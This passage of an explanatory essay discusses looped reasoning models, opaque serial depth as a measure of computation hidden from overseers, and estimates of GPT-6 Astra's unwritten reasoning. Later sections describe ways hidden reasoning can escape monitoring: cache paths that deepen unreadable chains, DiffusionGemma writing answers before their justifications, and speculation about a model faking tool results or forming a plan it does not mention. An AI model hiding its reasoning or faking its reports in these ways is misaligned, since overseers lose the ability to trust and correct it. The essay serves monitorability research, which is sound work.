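Even with one solver, the answer can be ready long before the state comes to rest. On Maze-Hard, both FPRM and the spherical model reached their final accuracy within 20 to 35 steps, but they ran for an average of 130 and 108 steps, respectively, before halting.

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, investigated the delay in a paper from October. They split FPRM's state near a solution into a slowly decaying back-and-forth motion and everything else. This motion keeps disturbing the rest, so the whole state settles only as fast as the motion decays. To test this, they removed the motion once and let the model continue unchanged. The state settled sooner, by about as much as they had calculated, and the decoded answer stayed the same.

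It would be wrong to conclude that the motion is useless. When Park and Rusch suppressed it before the answer had stabilized, accuracy fell. They therefore designed a model, QRR, that can rotate each token's state without affecting the answer, and its halting rule ignores this rotation. On Sudoku-Extreme it compared with FPRM as follows:

| | FPRM | QRR |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which it halted (%) | 100.0 | 98.0 |
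| Median steps before halting | 122 | 27 |
| Wrong answers among those (%) | 8.9 | 0.1 |
| Median running time (seconds) | 5.4 | 1.9 |

QRR took slightly more steps than FPRM (42 versus 36) on a set of mazes with only one possible route, so the speed-up depends on the task.

### More than one place to rest

The settled-state definition assumes there is a single settled state to inspect. If each application of f shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed proportion, there is exactly one fixed point, and applying f repeatedly converges to it from any starting state. The equation z = 0.5z + x has this property, but trained networks often don't.

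Ren and Liu found Sudokus for which HRM has two resting states, one with the right grid and one with a wrong grid. The model tends to go to whichever is nearer its starting point, and it sometimes stays at the wrong one for many segments before it jumps to the right one. Choosing either state as what the model knows would be arbitrary.

A defender of the definition can count the starting state as part of the model, because HRM always begins from the same state and so its path is determined. But a small change in how someone writes the puzzle can alter the path. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) reports that 89.3% of the Sudokus a baseline model failed became solvable under at least one of eight relabellings of the digits, such as swapping every 3 with every 7. A relabelled puzzle is the same question in different notation. The general form of the definition requires the answer to be reliable across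 such rewordings, so the model alone doesn't know these solutions. A model combined with a program that checks Sudoku grids might know them, because the program can pick out the right grid without having the answer in advance.

Developers can also build networks with only one resting state, and *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) cites a design by Winston and Kolter that guarantees this. But the single resting state can still be wrong. When Zela and colleagues made their trained model pull its state more strongly back toward the input at every step, all eight starts they tried ended in the same state on every test puzzle. Under the strongest pull, that state no longer solved the puzzle.

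### Resting on a wrong answer

The definition requires the settled answer to be right, so a model that settles on a wrong grid isn't really a counterexample. It doesn't know the solution, much as a person with a firm false belief doesn't know the truth.

A model can settle on a wrong answer, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use settling as evidence that an answer is right. In Zela and colleagues' tests, the spherical model correctly solved at least 99.7% of the Sudokus on which it halted. On mazes, the same design halted 99.2% of the time but was right in only 87.9% of those cases. Huang and colleagues found that choosing the run that settled best worked well for their own model but could do worse than a majority vote for TRM, and they call convergence a "learned proxy" rather than a certificate. Researchers need questions with known answers to measure how good this proxy is, and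 they don't have those answers in the cases that matter most for eliciting latent knowledge.

A model that reaches the right answer and then changes it is a harder case for the settled-state definition. Ren and Liu gave HRM very easy Sudokus, with only one row or one cell missing. On one of them, it had the right grid for two segments, then kept updating and spoiled it. It kept the solutions to such puzzles only about 75% of the time. The definition implies that HRM doesn't know a solution it could have output a moment earlier. A defender can reply that an answer the model can't keep was never secure. That is plausible here because the failure came from training HRM only on very hard puzzles. Adding easier ones removed the failure and raised accuracy on the hard test from 55.0% to 59.9%.

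### States that never rest

The state does not always settle. HRM's state wanders or oscillates on some of the puzzles it fails, and some of Huginn's states circle indefinitely. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four looped language models and found that three settled quickly while Ouro kept drifting.

A model designed to stop when it converges may stop before it reaches a fixed point. Daulbaev and colleagues tested FPRM on 1,000 Sudokus. It solved 89% of them, but the state in which it halted was never a fixed point to within 0.1%, and the typical gap was about 3%. Read strictly, the definition implies that FPRM knew none of the solutions it gave.

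The fix that suits Huginn, which is to require only that the decoded answer stop changing, also works for FPRM and QRR. It works less well for Ouro, whose answers can get worse when it runs for more than the four loops it was trained with, so its settled state is the wrong one to evaluate.

Replacing the solver is a more doubtful fix. The equation z = 1.5z + 3 has a fixed point at −6, which Newton's method finds in one step. Applying the equation repeatedly from 0 gives 3, 7.5, 14.25 and ever larger numbers, and damping the updates doesn't make them converge. If a network worked like this, a researcher could extract a resting state that the network would never reach in use. It seems better to count only states that the model's own loop can reach, but then the definition depends on the choice of solver again.

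### Too late to act on

FPRM took more than 3,769 steps on the slowest 5% of the Sudokus in Park and Rusch's test, and more than 168 seconds on the slowest 5% of runs. A system that has to act sooner must answer before its state has settled, as the model that sorted biographies did.

Suppose a robot uses the spherical model to cross a maze and sets off after 35 steps. By then the model usually has the route it will end up with, but its state takes about 70 more steps on average to come to rest. The robot would be following a route that, according to the definition, the model doesn't know yet. The definition works better here if it requires only the answer to settle. However, whether an answer has settled depends on what happens in later loops. A researcher can find out by running a copy of the model for longer, but that information isn't available to the robot when it sets off.

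The reverse problem arises with HRM on hard Sudokus. If the model has to answer while it is temporarily stuck at a wrong grid, it gives that grid, yet under the definition it already knows the solution it would have reached later. A defender of the definition could either cap the number of steps, which turns the definition into an ordinary loop budget, or accept the result and treat the settled state as implicit knowledge.

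That second reply is consistent, but the vault's owners can't use a state the system would have reached 400 steps later to learn what it had worked out when it chose its plan.

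## Opaque serial depth: counting the steps between readable points

If the vault's owners can't see what the system worked out before it chose its plan, they might still be able to limit how much it could have worked out. Korbak and colleagues argued that an ordinary transformer has to write down any sufficiently long series of steps. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a measure of how long a series a model can complete without writing it down. They called it opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can carry out between two points at which people can read its state.

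Opaque serial depth concerns the potential for unread reasoning and is not meant as an account of knowledge. But it gives exact meanings to two of the six budgets, which are a number of serial steps and everything between two pieces of readable text.

### Circuits and gates

The earlier tables counted each application of a layer as one step. That works for comparing versions of one model. It works badly for comparing designs, because it is unclear what counts as a layer, and some layers contain longer chains of arithmetic than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count gates in a circuit instead. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that each carry one number. They allow two kinds of gate:

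> two numbers in: an associative operation, such as adding, multiplying or taking the larger
> one number in: a function made of smooth pieces, such as an exponential or a square root

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each gate works at a fixed numerical precision and counts as one step. If every gate had its own processor, the calculation would take as many steps as the circuit's depth. Adding a million numbers would take only 20 steps, because the processors could add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

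Many circuits compute the same function, so the definition takes the shallowest:

> depth of a network = smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function

The circuit's size must also be at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Otherwise an enormous lookup table with the right output for every possible input would qualify, and a network that reasons at length would seem shallow.

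A network can take many more steps than necessary to compute its function. The one-variable model z = 0.5z + x from the discussion of fixed points does one multiplication and one addition per round, so ten rounds take 20 steps. But if z starts at 0, it always ends at about 1.998 times x. A single multiplication gives the same output, so the depth is 1.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a language model is probably intractable. But anyone can write down one circuit that performs the model's computation and measure its longest path. The true depth can't be greater than that, so all the published figures are upper bounds.

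Opaque serial depth is measured by marking some points in the circuit as readable and finding the depth between them. In an ordinary language model, every token the model writes is a readable point. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore has the same opaque depth as a single forward pass over the full text, even though its total serial depth is thousands of times greater.

### From nine steps to eleven thousand

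Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add up | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

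The four units in a layer work at the same time, so their steps count once. Each unit in the second layer adds four numbers, which takes two steps. The total is 9. With 1,024 units per hidden layer, each sum would take ten steps and the total would be 25, so making the layers 256 times as wide less than triples the depth.

For the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, which has a billion parameters, the same method gives:

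> depth ≤ 4,370 + 8 × log₂(number of tokens in the text)

The second term is small because only four of the model's 26 layers attend to the whole text. Each of these four layers sums over all the tokens twice. At the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens, the bound is 4,490. The bounds for the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters are 6,206, 8,754 and 11,662.

Calculating these bounds by hand takes hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that does it in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones because it misses some ways to shorten a circuit. They used the program to suggest that mixture-of-experts models are shallower than ordinary ones. Their example had a bound of 4,096, against 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but it had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they measured it on much shorter texts.

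Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, ran the program on the newer Gemma 4 family and got the opposite result, with a bound of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the ordinary 31-billion-parameter model. Either the mixture-of-experts design doesn't reliably reduce depth or some of these bounds are loose, and we can't tell which from the bounds alone.

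### How fast depth grows

The growth rates are more informative than the exact numbers. Let L be the number of layers, D the width of the hidden state, T the number of tokens and K the number of continuous thoughts. Leaving out constant factors, the opaque depth is at most:

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
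| Transformer with continuous thoughts | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Model with opaque memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A transformer's opaque serial depth barely grows with the length of the text, because a chain of hidden steps can only go up through the layers before it produces a token. In a recurrent network, the chain can also pass from each token to the next, so a text twice as long allows a chain nearly twice as long. Each continuous thought, as in Coconut, adds another full pass through the layers.

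Opaque memory is worse because it can extend the chain of unreadable steps from one conversation to the next. This happens if a model stores vectors that people can't read, then later retrieves them, computes with them and stores the results. The length of the chain then depends on how often people have used the system.

### Nodes rooted in natural language

All of these rates depend on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to the user. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what a point contains. They also suggest looking at how training shaped the point, since a model that learned to imitate human writing probably uses words much as people do.

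Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the second suggestion into a firm rule in September 2026. A point in the computation is rooted in natural language if it meets three conditions. Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human material there, such as text, code or images. The model must output only tokens that got their meaning from that training or from a person, as the end-of-text marker did, which excludes continuous thoughts, invented symbols and weighted mixtures of tokens. Developers must also not have changed the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. Otherwise they could write a hidden state as a long string of English words, decode it at the next step, and call the result readable.

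The rule's main advantage is that developers can apply it before they train anything. But it doesn't test whether anyone can read the text. Reinforcement learning might turn a model's chain of thought into gibberish, and the tokens would still count as rooted in natural language.

Redwood Research also allows more powerful gates, which can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, in circuits of up to 10²⁶ gates. Several operations on the same pair of numbers then count as one step. This lowers the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model from 4,490 to 1,954 without any change to the model.

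For a standard transformer, the depth of one pass is roughly:

> layers × (4 × ⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The logarithms come from sums over the hidden state and over the text, and the 17 covers the remaining steps in a layer. The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole text and that the feed-forward network is four times as wide as the hidden state. Neither assumption holds for the smallest Gemma 3 model, but the formula still gives 1,976 for that model, about 1% above the detailed count.

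Suppose a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 processes a text of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 13 and 17, so each layer adds 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.

| What happens before the next word | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| All 60 layers looped twice | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| 100 continuous thoughts | 100 × 5,160 | 516,000 |

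The last row follows Redwood Research's rule of multiplying by the number of thoughts. Counting the pass that writes the answer would add another 5,160.

Doubling the length of the text adds 60 steps, and doubling the width adds 240. Looping therefore adds far more depth than the usual ways of making a model larger. Redwood Research estimates that the depth of ordinary models doubles every three to four years, so a second loop adds as much depth as several years of growth. It found no open model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000 steps.

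The measure is sometimes high for a harmless reason. In each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro twice runs a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. Each run takes about 100 steps, which adds about 12,200 to the depth, but a routine with 16 inputs and no learned parameters can't plan anything. Redwood Research acknowledges this flaw in its definition. It also recommends reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, which at least cancels out differences in how people count steps.

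### A cache that lets depth grow with the text

The figure of 10,320 for two loops holds only if nothing passes from a late loop at one token to an early loop at the next, except through the written token. Some memory-saving methods violate this condition.

Normally, loop 3 at a new token reads only what loop 3 stored at earlier tokens. Keeping separate keys and values for every loop is expensive, and Geiping and colleagues describe a cheaper scheme for Huginn in which the loops share a limited number of slots. Suppose the model runs ten loops and has five slots. Loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites loop 2, and so on. When the model starts on the next token, loop 1 looks in its slot and finds results from loop 6:

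> token 1, loop 6 → token 2, loop 1 → … → token 2, loop 6 → token 3, loop 1 → …

Each new token lets the chain grow by five loops, so over 100 written tokens it can reach 10 + (99 × 5) = 505 loops, although no token gets more than ten. Geiping and colleagues point out that the computation becomes deeper than the number of loops.

The chain runs through stored vectors, not the written words, so the words could be filler. Opaque depth then grows with the length of the text, as in a recurrent network, and capping the loops per token doesn't prevent it.

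Ouro's developers created a similar path when they kept only the fourth loop's keys and values. The first loop at a new token then reads what the fourth loop stored at earlier tokens, which adds three loops per token. The change saved memory with little loss of accuracy, so other developers have a good reason to do the same. Neither experiment shows that a model reasons along such a path. But a developer who reports a low depth should say how the cache works and whether the figure is for one token or the whole answer.

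### When a tool makes a hidden state readable

DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model based on Gemma 4, shows how much opaque serial depth depends on which points count as readable. It starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, rather than writing one token at a time. Each step passes the current tokens and one vector per position to the next. The vector is an average of the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities at that position. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector is 0.6 times the "cat" vector plus 0.4 times the "dog" vector.

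People can read the tokens but can't directly read the vectors. Engels and colleagues calculated the bound both ways:

| Model | Readable points | Upper bound on opaque depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | Every written token | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma | The state after every step | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma | Only the finished text | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma has either 1.1 or 28.6 times the opaque serial depth of the model it came from. The larger figure assumes 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce that figure to about a third.

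To find out whether the vectors are readable, Engels and colleagues removed everything from them except a few likely tokens. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science, whether they kept only the eight most likely tokens or only those above 3% probability. On 800 prompts from real users, more than 85% of the tokens above 3% matched or resembled a word at the same or a nearby position in the finished text, even in the first steps, so the vectors mostly contain guesses about the text. The top eight tokens were harder to explain, because once the model is sure of a word, the other seven are close to noise.

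A follow-up, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, found that the model mostly needs only the single most likely token if it revises the text more gradually. In rare cases, though, it also uses the rest of the vector. The researchers asked the model to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later. It normally gave G and J. When they added some probability to H as the first letter, while leaving G ahead, the second letter changed from J to K, so the model was evidently computing with a letter that wasn't its leading guess. A person could still decode the vector as a mixture of G and H.

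Reading each state still doesn't explain how the model gets from one to the next. Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to put the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth step, the model's leading answer was 9. Three steps later, once it had filled in the reasoning below, it changed the 9 to 8. A reader of the finished text would see an answer followed by its justification, even though the model had worked partly in the opposite order.

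In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It often wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was necessary for the answer but doesn't appear in the finished text, so an overseer would need the intermediate states to see it.

Redwood Research knows of these findings but still counts DiffusionGemma as having high depth, because pretraining never gave mixtures of tokens a meaning. Redwood also expects tools for decoding hidden states to work less well on larger models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had taken the opposite view, that mixtures of tokens count as readable as long as training hadn't changed. The experiments support the lower depth figure for this model. Engels and colleagues warn that this result may not carry over to future models, since heavy reinforcement learning or a different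 design could make their vectors much more opaque.

### What depth can say about knowledge

Opaque serial depth can serve as the budget b in the general definition of knowledge, but it can't show what a model does with that budget. The program that calculates the bounds needs only a model's architecture, so a network with random weights, which knows nothing, gets the same number as a trained network with the same architecture. Trained models can also leave most of their depth unused, like the Coconut models that had their answer to a logic puzzle before the first continuous thought.

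A definition that sets the budget as a number of serial steps also has a problem with units. "Gemma 3 knows this at a depth of 2,000" might refer to a whole forward pass under Redwood Research's rules but less than half of one under the original rules. Researchers can fix the unit, but the depth is a minimum over all possible circuits, and the steps the model takes may be arranged quite differently. It makes more sense to base the budget on the operations the model performs as it runs.

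Under the definition based on readable text, what a model knows depends on what people can read, so it can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the *Frankenstein* model can run three loops before it writes anything. If people can read only its text, it counts as knowing the date as soon as it has the question. If somebody then invents a tool that decodes the state after every loop, the gap between readable points shrinks to one loop. The same model now counts as knowing the date only after the second loop, when "Percy Shelley" becomes readable.

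That dependence makes sense in a measure of oversight, since an overseer with a better tool has less hidden computation to worry about. It makes much less sense in a definition of knowledge, because inventing the tool doesn't change the circumstances in which the model could act on the date.

Redwood Research's rule removes the dependence on the reader by using the model's training as its criterion, but the word "readable" then means little. If the chain of thought had turned into gibberish, the rule would still divide the computation at every token, even though an overseer would learn nothing at those points.

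Opaque serial depth could support the claim that a model can't have worked something out unseen. To make that claim, a researcher needs an upper bound on the model's depth and a reason to think that reaching the conclusion takes more steps than that.

### How low a bound has to be

The second requirement is harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems can't be solved by circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For 131,072 tokens, that logarithm is 17. The 60-layer model has a depth bound of 5,160 for a single pass, about 300 times as much, and the conjectures don't establish what a circuit of that depth can't do.

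Even a small increase in depth, well short of hundreds of loops, can let a model solve a new class of problems. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length can decide whether two points in a graph are connected, which fixed-depth transformers can't do if standard conjectures hold. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) analyses how much looping adds to transformers that also have filler tokens to compute in.

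The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has asked specialists in circuit complexity about this kind of argument. According to his summary, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, they answered that a limit on depth is not very informative unless it is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds is "a fake bound". The article assumes that he means hundreds of layers, since existing models already exceed 100 serial operations. This is a second-hand report of informal conversations, but it fits the theory, because proofs about what shallow circuits can't do concern far smaller depths than any large language model has.

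Fabien Roger had set a much higher limit in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, written for a forecasting question. By his definition, a system relies mainly on text only if every chain of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through words or pieces of words. He counts only heavy operations, such as matrix multiplications, at four per layer. One pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that depth could make about 250 passes without writing anything and stay within the limit. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* uses the same limit to define neuralese, the name some researchers use for long chains of reasoning in hidden states.

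This limit is in Roger's units, so it can't be compared directly with depths in Redwood Research's units. The 60-layer model with 100 continuous thoughts has a depth of 100 × 60 × 4 = 24,000 in Roger's units, which is well within the limit. Its depth in Redwood Research's units is 516,000, about five times the number given for the limit. The model would need more than 416 thoughts in a row to exceed the limit, which is a depth of about 2.1 million in Redwood Research's units.

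That is a lot of unread reasoning. Roger compares it with the brain, where 100,000 steps in a row would take 1 minute and 40 seconds if a neuron takes a millisecond to respond. A person can form a plan in that time and decide not to mention it.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* finds Irving's objection plausible and suggests that much smaller increases could matter. It guesses that twice the depth of GPT-4 wouldn't be enough for a model to devise a robust way to fake its tools' results, but that 10 or 20 times might be. If GPT-4's depth is roughly GPT-3's 400 operations, 20 times that is 8,000, less than a tenth of Roger's limit. The article also cites a study of open models in which the no-CoT time horizon doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in layers, though it warns that other differences between the models may explain part of this.

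That trend implies that doubling a model's depth with extra layers multiplies its horizon by about six. Loops added much less in Thinking Machines' research model, whose horizon grew about 2.3-fold between one loop and three. That change doubles the depth if the model repeats half of its layers, as the released version does. Two models with the same depth can therefore differ a good deal in what they can work out without writing readable steps, and a limit based on one kind of model may be wrong for the other.

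Depth is still useful for spotting large changes in design, and it can be calculated without training the model. An increase from 5,160 to 516,000 is a warning however depth is counted. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* recommends depth as a baseline for company policies, and asks companies to state what evidence from stress tests would show that a deeper design is no harder to monitor.

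The limit that matters for a particular conclusion is the smallest number of steps that leads to it. The *Frankenstein* date takes at least 18 steps, which is known only because the example was built that way. Nobody knows how few steps the vault's system would need to foresee that a thief will tamper with the camera.

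## GPT-6 Astra: a deployed model whose loop count is not public

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, the news site The Information had reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Anyone can put questions to Astra, but people outside OpenAI don't know how many internal steps it takes or how much computation goes into an answer.

### What OpenAI has said

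According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* adds that The Information described the method as similar to Huginn's and wrote that OpenAI was limiting its use so that the written reasoning would stay legible.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He called the reporting "confused" but, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* points out, didn't deny that Astra uses recurrent depth. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

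OpenAI's publications around the release don't give a loop count for GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) discusses why written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing, but doesn't mention looping. The account of training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify an architecture or loop count.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Information's report and Pachocki's reply predate this version, so neither establishes how deep it is or whether it loops. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens". More loops could have that effect, but so could any improvement that reduces mistakes.

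Pachocki's statement about the original Astra is consistent with many designs. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, but if it was 120 layers, Astra could apply up to 240 layers to each token. It could have 240 layers and no loops, 120 layers run twice, or 60 layers run four times. If only ten of the 60 layers repeated, those ten could run 19 times, because 50 + (10 × 19) = 240.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has three or four loops, assuming its stack of layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4's. This is sensible if the whole stack repeats. The article also mentions Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model that uses two loops.

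The loop count might also be adjustable, though nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it is. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. Such a dial is possible, since Huginn can run the same weights at 8, 32 or 64 loops. Greenblatt also asked whether a small amount of fine-tuning would make extra loops useful.

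### Measuring unwritten reasoning in human minutes

Outsiders can still measure what Astra gets right when it writes no reasoning before answering. *Think Fast: Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, June 2026) describes a method for estimating the time horizons of models that answer without a chain of thought (CoT). The study tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, general knowledge and other areas. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

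The method needs to know how long each question takes an average person with pencil, paper and a calculator but no AI. Some benchmarks came with this information, and the researchers ran small human trials for others. For the rest, they had the model Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the times after seeing examples of real ones. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, which is equivalent to:

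> success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ˢ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the success rate is 50%. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and model runs.

GPT-5.5 had an estimated horizon of about 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from under one minute to 62 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every 373 days. If that trend continued, it would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

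The researchers also measured difficulty in tokens. Another model, o3-mini, attempted each question eight times with written reasoning, and the question's difficulty was the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, meaning it could answer about half the questions of that difficulty without writing any reasoning.

Ward and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, partly because reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately and may be bad at it. They also acknowledge that some questions test recall, so the horizon reflects both stored facts and conclusions. The loop experiments suggest that these two behave differently.

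### Ten benchmarks that don't exist

Researchers later ran Astra on 37 benchmarks from the *Think Fast* suite, 31 of which need only a short answer. It scored 98% or more on ten of them, whereas GPT-5.5 had done so on four. Such high scores are a problem for the method because a test that a model almost never fails does little to show where its success rate would drop to 50%.

The curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks put Astra's horizon at 2.5 hours, but it was so flat that it also implied 20% success on tasks that take a person 375 hours. The researchers added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

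They argued that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles. It solved 31% of Sudokus and 15% of KenKens (number puzzles similar to Sudoku), so much longer puzzles of the same kind would probably defeat it. They settled on ten hypothetical benchmarks to balance the ten that Astra had almost perfected. The choice has a large effect on the result:

| Hypothetical benchmarks, from 2 hours up | Median horizon | 95% interval |
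|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

The table gives medians over the random resamples, so its values differ from the single fits of 2.5 hours and 19 minutes. The lower end of the interval hardly moves, but the upper end comes almost entirely from the assumed zeros, so "at least about 8 minutes" is much better supported than "at most an hour".

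A critic objected to the zeros because nothing in the real results shows Astra's success collapsing at two hours. The critic wouldn't have been surprised to see it solve 60% of new tasks lasting two to four hours. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success doesn't fall smoothly as tasks get longer.

The individual benchmarks support the objection. Astra's median horizon was 15 seconds on KenKen, 28 seconds on crosswords and 24 minutes on competition maths. The maths horizon is about a hundred times the KenKen one, so a single figure for the whole suite depends mainly on which benchmarks it includes. Leaving out those on which Astra scores nearly perfectly gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because those are the tasks it does best.

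The point at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time depends much less on the invented benchmark scores. It is about 1 minute without them and 1.5 minutes with them. A definition of knowledge that tolerates few errors should use a figure like this one, even though it is less striking than 19 minutes.

Astra and GPT-5.5 can also be compared without horizons, using their benchmark scores. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its scores averaged 19.5 percentage points higher across all 37. Scores rose from 39% with GPT-5.5 to 77% with Astra on competition maths, and from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only from 25% to 31% on Sudoku.

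### From Belgrade to boron

Counting the lookups in a question gives a more direct idea of how many a model can chain together. A researcher wrote 24 test prompts, most of them questions that require chained lookups, and told Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to begin their replies with the final answer. The researcher ran each prompt at least 20 times on each model. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every reply.

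In one question, the model has to find the inventor who gave his name to Belgrade's international airport, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number:

> Belgrade → Nikola Tesla → five letters → boron

Other versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it. The longest refers to the national capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace:

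> Einstein → Ulm → Danube → Belgrade → Nikola Tesla → five letters → boron

| The question starts from | Steps to boron | Tries per model | Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| The Danube | 4 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Ulm | 5 | 50 | 62 | 4 |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. The fall to 20% is too large to be chance, even with only 20 tries, since four right answers out of 20 suggest a true rate between about 6% and 44%. Astra almost certainly has Einstein's birthplace stored, so this fall looks like a failure to finish a longer chain rather than a missing fact.

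Astra does not seem to have relied on the clue that the airport is named after an inventor. Few international airports are, so a model could guess Tesla from this clue without working out which city the question means. But every version of the question contains the clue, so if Astra had relied on it, its accuracy wouldn't have depended so heavily on how the question described Belgrade.

But more steps don't always make a question harder. Another prompt asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. Astra was right every time and Sol never was. A longer version replaces "sake" with "the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white". Astra was still right every time, and Sol was right once in 20 tries. Facts that are easier to retrieve may take up less of the forward pass. Both models failed every time on a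 cipher they had to work out from a single example.

The test is small and uses hand-picked questions, but it shows that human minutes can be a poor unit of difficulty for a model. Someone who knows the relevant facts could probably get from Einstein to boron in under two minutes. Astra usually fails to do so, even though its horizon on competition maths is 24 minutes. The maths problems may take people longer without requiring more steps in a row from the model.

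### Five hundred numbers with no content

The researchers who estimated Astra's horizon also tried padding the prompt. After each question they added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, which contain no information about the answer. On competition maths, where Astra scored 77.1% without filler, the padding had this effect:

| Filler tokens | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score (percentage points) | +2.1 | +6.5 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |

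The gain from 500 filler tokens has a 95% interval of 10.0 to 14.6 points, so it is unlikely to be noise. The effect was smaller on other tests, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where 500 tokens added 3.7 points. On a numerical strategy benchmark, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

Like the pause tokens in the Coconut experiments, these numbers add almost no serial depth, so depth can't have been the only limit on Astra's maths score. Some of the problems it missed must have needed more parallel computation or more places to hold intermediate results.

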